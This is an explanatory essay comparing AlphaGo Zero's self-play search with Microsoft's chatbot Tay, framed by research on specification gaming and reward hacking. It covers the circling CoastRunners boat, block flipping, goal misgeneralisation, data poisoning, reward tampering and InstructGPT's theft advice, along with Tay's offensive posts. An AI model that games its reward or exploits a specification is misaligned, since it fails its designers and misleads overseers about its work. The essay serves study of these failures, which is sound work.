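# Specification gaming and unexpected behaviour in learned systems: AlphaGo Zero's moves and Microsoft's Tay

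## The two systems and the terms needed to compare them

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer specifying what they will do in each situation. Some act in ways their designers did not foresee. Specification gaming is one kind of unforeseen behaviour, in which a system satisfies the literal specification without achieving the outcome the designer intended. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, surprised people in very different ways.

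DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of games between people, while the new program started with random moves and learned from games against itself, a method known as self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the technical paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the details. After about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second, larger instance, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. During training, the program came to prefer some sequences of moves that human players had not known.

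AlphaGo Zero started with slightly more than the rules of Go, though people often say it learned from the rules alone. Silver and colleagues list what else the engineers supplied, including a network shaped to fit the grid of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the phrase "blank slate" for similar reasons. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts that he regarded the program as a hybrid of learned behaviour and prior human knowledge, and pointed out that it could not cope with variations of the game without further training. The objection is fair, but AlphaGo Zero trained on no human games, so it cannot have copied its unusual moves from people.

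Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's research arm and its Bing search unit developed it together. Microsoft's own account is *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by its head of research, Peter Lee. Tay was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China called XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users, and wanted to find out whether a similar program would appeal to people in a very different culture. Within a day Tay was posting racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users.

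### Terms from machine learning

An **objective function** is the formula used to score a system's output, and the goal of training or search is to maximise that score. A navigation app might score each route as minus its travel time in minutes and recommend the route with the highest score. It may then send drivers past a school at closing time, because the formula does not include the risk to children.

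In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much **reward** as possible over time. The reward is a number the system receives for what it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for moving the mug closer to its place in the sink, and negative reward for breaking it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on how the reward signal defines which events are good and bad for the system. If the designer forgets to penalise a wet floor, wetting the floor does not reduce the robot's reward.

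A **policy** is the rule, here usually a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For example, a goalkeeper's policy for penalties might be to dive left 60% of the time, dive right 30% and stay put 10%. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more probable.

**Training data** are the examples from which a system learns. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or genuine. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) expresses mathematically how the source of the examples matters. When a system learns from data, the examples (*x*, *y*) come from a fixed distribution *D*, which the system does not affect. Training looks for the function *h* that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*))],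 where ℓ measures how wrong the answer *h*(*x*) is when *y* is correct. When a system learns from experience, training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward E[*R*] over sequences of situations and actions. The probabilities of these sequences depend on π, so the system's actions affect what it sees next and therefore what it learns from.

**Online learning** is learning that continues during use, from the data that users supply. For example, a phone keyboard may start to suggest a street name after its owner has typed it a few times. Microsoft advertised Tay as learning this way, promising on the chatbot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Lee also wrote that the company expected the AI to improve through more interaction. Neither statement explains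 which parts of the program changed in response to users, or how quickly, and any account of Tay's learning has to do without those details. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* treats the case as an example of poor corporate transparency.

A **proxy** is a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot could earn a high reward by pushing things under the tables. Engagement, meaning how much users respond to a system, can also serve as a proxy, because a company can count replies and shares far more easily than it can count good conversations.

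### As much Go as the comparison needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures a stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Each player tries to fence off more of the board than the opponent, and the enclosed empty points are called territory. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind used for its matches and evaluation games, each player's score is their stones on the board plus their territory. White receives extra points, normally 7.5, to compensate for moving second, and the half point prevents ties.

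The player with the higher total wins, whatever the margin. One of the self-play games that Silver and colleagues published, from the seventieth hour of training, had several battles across the board, and White won it by half a point.

Many games never reach the count, because a player who sees no way to win resigns. The opponent then wins with no margin recorded. AlphaGo Zero also resigned games during self-play, whenever its estimate of its chances fell below a threshold. This saved computing time but risked resigning games that the program could still have won. The engineers played out 10% of the games to the end to measure such mistakes, and set the threshold to keep them below 5%.

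Players also study joseki, established sequences of moves in a corner of the board. Corners matter early in the game because two edges of the board already enclose part of the territory there. Joseki are roughly like standard openings in chess, except that each concerns only one corner. They reflect the judgement of generations of players, so a program that abandons them attracts attention.

### How the two cases came to be paired

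AlphaGo and Tay came to be compared largely because of timing. AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016, and Tay went online eight days later. The comparison goes back at least to April 2016, when the World Economic Forum published *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?*, an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer contrasted a game that has specific rules and a clear goal with the real world, where an unpredictable environment may expose a software error with disastrous consequences. He took the contrast as a warning, and went on to discuss machines more intelligent than people.

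Singer was writing about the program that beat Lee, since AlphaGo Zero did not yet exist. He described it as having played a huge number of games and adopted the strategies that worked, but left out its first stage of training, in which it learned to predict the moves of human experts. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the AlphaGo of 2016 and Tay both drew on material that people had produced.

Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom '16* (2016) reports an October 2016 talk in which the computer scientist Jennifer Neville contrasted Go with conversation. A Go program has to follow the rules and win, but she asked how a person would define a successful conversation. She thought the next challenge was to learn from feedback that is subtle, inconsistent and often delayed. Delay seems the least important of these, because AlphaGo Zero learns from a single reward at the end of a game, perhaps hundreds of moves after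 the decision that mattered. Inconsistent feedback is a harder problem, because the same remark may please one person and offend another.

By February 2018 DeepMind had produced AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gave AlphaZero's objective in chess as maximising a score of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. It gave Tay's objective as engaging people, and quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who attributed Tay's racist insults to the pursuit of engagement. Singer and Neville had said that Tay lacked a clear goal. This account makes the stronger claim that Tay had one and achieved it.

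Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combined the two kinds of system in a thought experiment. A company trains a chatbot on text from the web, releases it to hundreds of millions of users, and then lets it keep learning by reinforcement, with a reward for making people happy. The chatbot might discover that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and steer its conversations to make them so. They cited AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence that an optimiser strong enough to find such unanticipated solutions already exists. The argument is a useful warning about a possible design, but it does not describe Tay, because they stipulate the chatbot's reward and nobody outside Microsoft can simply assume that Tay had one.

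### Where the cases differ

AlphaGo Zero trained inside a closed game. It had the complete rules and could compute the exact position that would follow any move. Nobody outside DeepMind could enter a move or alter a result. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the successes with games had all come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Tay operated on an open network, where any user could write to it. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but it could prepare only for the kinds of abuse its staff had thought of. Lee conceded that the staff had overlooked the kind that occurred.

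The two systems also learned from very different data. In each round of training, the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero yet played 25,000 games against itself, with both sides choosing moves to win. Tay's new data came from strangers. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) stresses that they knew they were dealing with a system they could manipulate for their own purposes, unlike people whose ordinary chats Microsoft might have collected. This probably matters more than their being human, since the 2016 AlphaGo learned without comparable trouble from human experts who had been trying to win at Go.

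AlphaGo Zero's training assigned +1 to the winner of each game and −1 to the loser. The usual human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that gives a definite result for any position. Conversation has no equivalent score. According to *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Tay's creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment, which also put them at odds with other users. One of these groups could easily have given +1 to a message that another would have given −1.

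Despite these differences, the two systems can arguably be treated as examples of the same thing. Dharna and colleagues argue that a single optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and harmful exploits, because the search favours whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of it or approved. This fits AlphaGo Zero, whose reward is public. Other authors who cite Tay or similar chatbots do not commit to that explanation. Gabriel mentions abusive chatbots as real examples of misalignment, but discusses reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, as a challenge for more powerful systems. *The Shadow Self* (2026) uses Tay as a classic example in its discussion of value misalignment and attributes the offensive messages to manipulation by malicious users. Whether one mechanism explains both cases therefore depends largely on whether Tay was maximising some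 score when it turned offensive or reproducing what people had fed it.

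## When an unexpected solution counts as specification gaming

To decide whether AlphaGo Zero or Tay gamed its specification, we need a definition that excludes other kinds of surprise. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind give the usual one in *Specification gaming* (2020): a system satisfies the literal specification but does not achieve the intended outcome. They compare such a system to a student who earns a reward for good homework by copying someone else's answers.

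A behaviour has to meet both parts of the definition. A robot arm that drops the block it should be lifting does not achieve the intended outcome, but it does not earn the reward either, so this is not specification gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an earlier post that gathered cases from several existing lists, similarly reserves the term for behaviours that are clearly hacks, as opposed to suboptimal solutions, and calls the category "somewhat vague".

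### Two clear cases

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. Krakovna and colleagues take their main example from this work. The intended outcome was a red brick on top of a blue one, but the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick.

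When the red block sits on the blue one, its bottom face is one block's height above the table. That face is about as high when the red block lies upside down on the table, because it is then on top. The agent flipped the block over, which is much easier than lifting it and placing it accurately, and got the reward without building a stack.

A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the flip. The default reward that Popov and colleagues describe was simpler, giving 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A flip would earn nothing under that reward, so it would count as a failure rather than as gaming.

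The second case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes first-hand. The boat was meant to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The reward was the game's own score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the route but does not directly depend on progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

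Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's slightly different account, the researchers adopted the game's existing score and assumed that it reflected the informal goal of finishing. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course with no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. Reading the reward function alone would therefore not have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to count the training environment as part of the specification.

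### A formal version

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise by representing the designer's intention as a second reward function, the true reward. Let *J*₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and *J*₂(π) the total true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

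Some change of policy raises the expected value of the proxy but lowers the expected value of what the designer cares about.

For example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
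| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always have this effect. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for a clean attic and a clean bedroom and ignores the kitchen. Any change that raises this proxy adds at least one clean room and loses at most a clean kitchen, so the owner may gain nothing but cannot end up worse off. Treating unequal rooms as equal can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, a higher score than a clean kitchen.

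The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not. When a policy can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the result is much less encouraging. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*(*s*, *a*),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Small changes in the probabilities trade a little of one thing for a little of another. If the proxy and the true reward put different relative values on those things, some trade will raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all such policies, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards values every policy the same.

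Almost any proxy is hackable under this definition, so hackability is weak evidence against a proxy. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative. They also cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to keep optimising.

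CoastRunners fits the definition. If the average human score is set at 100 and the agent's is 120, switching from racing to circling raises the proxy by 20. It also lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, where 1 means finishing the race and 0 means not finishing.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of doing the task. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the base policy might be typical human driving, and the true reward might be minus everyone's total commuting time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

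This definition is probably closer to how people use the term, because a policy that is merely worse than some alternative no longer counts. However, whether a policy counts as hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. The circling boat is hacking when compared with people who race, but not when compared with a boat that steers at random, because that boat never finishes either and the circling boat does no worse.

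### The spectrum of unexpected solutions

The formal definitions take the true reward as given, but in practice nobody has it written down, which causes most of the difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable. The undesirable ones, such as the flipped block, result from an incorrect specification, while the desirable ones, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised Go experts, result from a correct one. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

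They also point out that the same behaviour can be good or bad depending on the purpose of the work. When researchers use Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can achieve a given objective, it does not matter if an agent gets its high score through a loophole. A loophole does matter to someone who needs a stack of blocks, even though the learning algorithm works correctly in both cases.

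So the behaviour alone cannot show whether a solution counts as specification gaming. A designer who wanted to inspect the underside of a block would count flipping it as a success. But once the intended outcome is fixed, whether the system achieved it is usually a question of fact rather than taste, and anyone can check whether the red block is on top of the blue one. The admission by Krakovna and colleagues seems right mainly when the designers had not decided beforehand what they would accept.

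Several of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected are useful tests of this. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to search for optical experiments that would produce complex forms of quantum entanglement. He had assumed that the components he allowed it to use could produce no more than nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with ten. The result was unexpected but not unintended, because it was exactly the sort of thing he was looking for.

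A harder case is a reinforcement learning controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets for fusion research. The controller kept the plasma stable, as the researchers wanted, but it used coils meant for a different purpose and put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that it had found a new strategy and asked the team not to use it again. Nothing in the training had ruled out those coils, but the intention to protect the machine is not hard to infer, because engineers were already avoiding this use of them before the experiment for fear of the strain.

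Sometimes researchers have no earlier intention against which to judge a solution. In a study of how a simulated humanoid robot could walk, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot's torso dropped too low, to see what gaits would emerge. They were recording the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and had thought a value near zero impossible. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting a weakness in the environment. It could just as well count as a successful search, since the researchers had removed the rule on purpose and wanted variety.

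These cases suggest that people can sometimes determine a designer's intent after the fact if they have evidence from before the result, such as a stated purpose or an established engineering practice. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a benchmark for racing games, which makes its claim about the intended goal easy to believe. A designer's reaction to the result is weaker evidence, because liking an outcome or being embarrassed by it may change what people believe they would have asked for.

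Writing down the acceptable outcomes before training would help only partly, because a written statement of intent is also a kind of specification. The people who forgot to protect the coils in the training setup could have forgotten to mention them in the statement too.

### Failures that resemble gaming

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It received positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied the agent, so following the bot was a good way to earn reward.

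The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving, and did far worse than a policy of random actions.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though the reward in training was correct. The agent here was still competent, because it could find its way past obstacles and used that ability to follow the wrong guide. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues do not count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer doing anything coherent.

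Goal misgeneralisation does not require reinforcement learning. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, gave the language model Gopher ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". The examples were correct, but they fit both the rule of asking for whatever is missing and the rule of always asking something before answering.

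The technical paper distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming results from a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralisation results from a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives, which can arise because the training data fit more than one goal.

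The boundary is not always clear. If the specification includes the training environment, an environment in which every partner is trustworthy was arguably a bad specification, which would make the anti-expert case a specification failure too. A more useful test is whether the behaviour increases reward in the situation where it occurs. The boat scored more by circling than it could have by racing. The agent that followed the anti-expert lost reward, so it cannot have been exploiting a flaw in how the reward scored that behaviour.

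Applying this test requires knowing what the training rewarded, and even insiders may not be sure. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative on harmless questions and did the same on harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the training feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the classification open.

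A side effect is unrelated to the main objective and can do harm even when the system achieves the intended outcome. The strain on the tokamak is better described as a side effect than as gaming, because the plasma really was stable. The formal definition of hackability does not make this distinction. If the true reward includes wear on the machine, a proxy that measures only stability is hackable.

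Data poisoning means deliberately supplying training data so that a system learns what the attacker wants. The system need not find any loophole, and it may learn from the bad data just as its designers meant it to learn from good data. Reward tampering means that the system itself interferes with its reward, for instance by altering the sensor or memory that produces it. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

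### What 26 anecdotes can show

Much of the evidence about specification gaming consists of stories that researchers tell each other. These are hard to verify, so Dharna and colleagues wanted to record them properly. They published a call on social media and through their professional networks for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also contacted some researchers directly, including some who had told them a good story over drinks at a conference.

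The collection has 26 accounts, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts. The collection mostly leaves out tests of whether a model would deceive or blackmail someone, because the aim was to record surprises that came up during other research. Dharna and colleagues sorted the accounts into five categories, which they say overlap somewhat.

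| Category | Accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman performance | 4 | A poker program made bets many times larger than the pot, and professionals later adopted the tactic |
| Exploiting reward and score functions | 6 | StarCraft II agents let enemy shields regenerate so that they could earn reward for damaging them again |
| Exploiting weaknesses in the environment | 6 | Agents playing hide-and-seek "surfed" on boxes because of a quirk in the simulated physics |
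| Foundation models, such as large language models | 6 | A model trained to write positive text turned every story into a wedding party |
| AI for science | 4 | Krenn's program found ten-dimensional entanglement |

Not all 26 accounts in these categories are cases of specification gaming. The first and last categories include many outcomes that the researchers welcomed. The fourth groups accounts by type of system, and one of them describes a language model that exploited nothing but remarked that an odd sentence about pizza toppings might be a test.

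Whether an account is classed as a bad reward or a bad environment can depend on how the researchers fixed the problem. In another StarCraft II account, the agents ran outside the area where they could control their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so the account is listed under the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that it would have been listed under the reward if the researchers had chosen to penalise the agents instead. The number of accounts in each category is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of flaw is more common.

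Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. This may well be true, and many experienced researchers evidently believe it, but the collection cannot establish it because nobody counted the training runs that went as planned. The call was for surprises, and people are more likely to remember and submit dramatic ones. But the collection also omits any exploit that nobody noticed, so it could overstate or understate how common such behaviour is. The roughly 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020 have the same limitation. Both collections can show that such behaviour is possible, and in how many different ways it comes about.

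Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, and say that these provide little information about how likely it is in practice. They would like researchers to vary features that stayed fixed during training and measure what fraction of the changes make the system pursue the wrong goal.

Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) hand-built proxy rewards for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. This is better evidence of how often reward hacking occurs than any number of anecdotes, but nine settings is a small sample, and the experimenters chose the proxies themselves.

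The rate also depends on how good the system is at searching. In one account from the 2026 collection, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle. It succeeded 40% of the time, mostly by staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the software registered a success. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment hadn't found this trick, so a count based on them would have missed it.

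## How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network ranks moves and estimates who is winning. The search tests these moves by looking ahead, so the program may play one that the network ranked very low. Silver and colleagues describe both parts in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish.

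### The network

The network receives the board as a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, one for the current position and one for each of the previous seven, and another eight do the same for the opponent's. The history is necessary because Go forbids repeated positions, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. The last grid shows which colour moves next, which matters because only White receives extra points.

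For a position *s*, the network computes

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*; θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first output, *p*, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. These are the prior probabilities of the moves, before any search. The second output, *v*, estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On this scale 0 means even chances, and 0.30 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning.

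Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Merging them made the predictions of professional moves slightly less accurate but the evaluations more accurate, and raised the program's strength by about 600 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

### One simulation

The program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and averages the evaluations it finds. In self-play it runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It stores the results in a tree that starts from the current position and branches at each possible move. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the program keeps the prior probability *P*(*s*, *a*), the number of visits *N*(*s*, *a*), the total of the evaluations found beyond that move,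 and their average *Q*(*s*, *a*).

A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*, where

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(total visits to all moves from *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* measures how well the move has done on average so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits that move and grows slowly as the search visits others. At first the search mostly follows the priors, but after enough visits it mostly follows *Q*.

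When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program rotates or reflects the board in one of eight ways, chosen at random, and the network evaluates it once. The program then adds the position to the tree, gives each legal move its prior from *p*, and sets each move's visits and average to zero. It goes back along the path it followed, adding one visit to each move on it and updating the averages with *v*.

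A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of *v* has to change at each step back up the tree. The published formula leaves this out, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), which applies a similar design to Chinese chess, includes it. With this change, the search picks the opponent's replies for their value to the opponent. A move that works only if the opponent plays badly should therefore lose its high average as the search finds better replies.

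Older versions of AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with quick, rough moves. AlphaGo Zero does not, so unless a simulation reaches the end of a game, its evaluation depends entirely on *v*. This makes *v* a proxy for winning, and a search for high values could select positions that the network has overrated. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that averaging reduces this danger because errors tend to cancel out over many positions. Traditional chess programs instead pass the value of the best line up the tree, and can pass the largest errors up with it. Averaging would not help much if the network overrated a whole family of similar positions.

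The search constant *c* controls how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues do not give its value. KataGo, a later Go program trained in a similar way, uses 1.1 (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) found that 0.1 worked well with small numbers of simulations and that larger searches needed a higher constant.

### A worked example

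In this invented example, the search constant is 1, only three moves are worth listing, and the search has made 100 visits so far. The square root of 100 is 10, so move A has *U* = 0.60 × 10 / 61, or about 0.098.

| Move | Prior *P* | Average *Q* | Visits *N* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
| B | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.093 | 0.143 |

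Move B has the highest total, by a very small margin, so the next simulation tries it. The network gave B a probability of only 2%, but the bonus for an unvisited move grows as simulations try other moves.

Suppose the network evaluates the position after B at −0.30 for the opponent, who is now to move. That counts as 0.30 for B. With 101 visits in total and one visit to B, the new total for B is

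0.30 + 0.02 × √101 / 2 ≈ 0.40.

A's total is still about 0.199 and C's about 0.143, so the search returns to B and evaluates one of the opponent's replies. If that evaluation is −0.40 for B, B's average falls to −0.05 and its total to about 0.02, and the search goes back to A. If the evaluations stay near 0.30, the search keeps visiting B.

The first evaluation matters a lot for a move with a low prior. If B's had been −0.10 instead of 0.30, and the averages for A and C had not changed, the search would not have tried B again until it had made about 540 visits. If it had been −0.30, the search would have finished all 1,600 simulations without trying B again. In informal tests, Wu saw that a good move could get a bad first evaluation and remain undiscovered. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of further visits to any move that the search has tried at the starting position.

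The example also depends on the rule that an unvisited move starts with an average of 0, as if the game were even. If A's average had been 0.50, B's total of 0.200 would have been far too low for the search to choose B. The search therefore tries fewer new moves for a player who is far ahead than for one who is far behind, whose known moves all have negative averages. KataGo instead estimates an unvisited move from the average value of the position in which it would be played, usually with a small deduction.

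Now suppose that B's average stays at 0.30 for the rest of the search, A's at 0.10 and C's at 0.05. The formula then gives these results after 1,600 visits:

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits | Share of visits | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 119 | 7% | 0.300 |
| B | 0.02 | 1,421 | 89% | 0.301 |
| C | 0.38 | 60 | 4% | 0.299 |

The totals are almost equal because the search always visits the move with the highest total, and each visit reduces that move's bonus. B has a much better average than the others, so it needs only a tiny bonus to match their totals and can receive most of the visits.

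### From visits to a move

The program chooses its move by the number of visits. It plays move *a* with probability

π(*a*) = *N*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ *N*(*b*)^(1/τ),

where the sum covers all the moves *b*, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Averages would be a less reliable guide, because a single evaluation can be wrong. Just after B's first visit in the example, B had the best average, but the program had checked it only once and had visited A 60 times.

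At a temperature of 1, the probability of each move is proportional to its visit count, so after the first 100 visits the program would play A 60% of the time and C 40%. At 0.5, the program squares the visit counts first, so it would play A 69% of the time and C 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always plays the most visited move.

In self-play, the temperature is 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and close to 0 afterwards. The higher temperature varies the early moves, which gives the network many different positions to learn from. Evaluation games use a temperature near 0 throughout to get the strongest play. After each move, the program keeps the part of the search tree that follows from it for the next search and discards the rest.

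#### Random noise

Temperature can only vary the choice among moves that the search has visited. With a search constant of 1, the bonus for an unvisited move after 1,600 visits is 40 times its prior. If the best moves have totals (value plus bonus) of about 0.2, the search never visits a move with a prior below 0.5%.

To counter this, the program adds random noise to the priors at the starting position of each search in self-play:

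*P*(*a*) = 0.75 × *p*(*a*) + 0.25 × η(*a*).

The numbers η(*a*) are random and add up to 1 over all the moves. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03, which usually concentrates most of the sum on a few moves. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.1% and receives η = 0.10. Its prior rises to about 2.6%, and it will overtake a total of 0.2 after about 60 visits, which it would not do at all with its original prior.

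The noise therefore makes the program examine moves that the network would otherwise effectively rule out. Wu says its purpose is "to aid discovery of unexpected moves". The noise does not make the program play these moves, because a move that gets bad evaluations will receive few further visits.

The visits also serve as training data, and most of the moves that the noise promotes are bad, so the network learns to give those moves slightly too much probability. KataGo subtracts many of these extra visits before training, unless the search has found the move to be good.

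#### Resignation

The program resigns only when the value of the current position and the value of its best next move are both below the resignation threshold.

When one side resigns, the reward for that game depends on the program's own evaluation of the position, because the final board is not scored. If the program wrongly evaluated some type of position as lost, it could keep resigning such positions, and training on those losses would reinforce the error. The program always plays 10% of games to the end, which provides a check on this, but mistakes in a rare type of position could contribute very little to an overall error rate of 5%.

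### How the games train the network

For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the search probabilities π and the result *z*, which is the game's reward of +1 or −1 for the player to move in that position. Training uses positions sampled at random from the latest 500,000 games, in batches of 2,048, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

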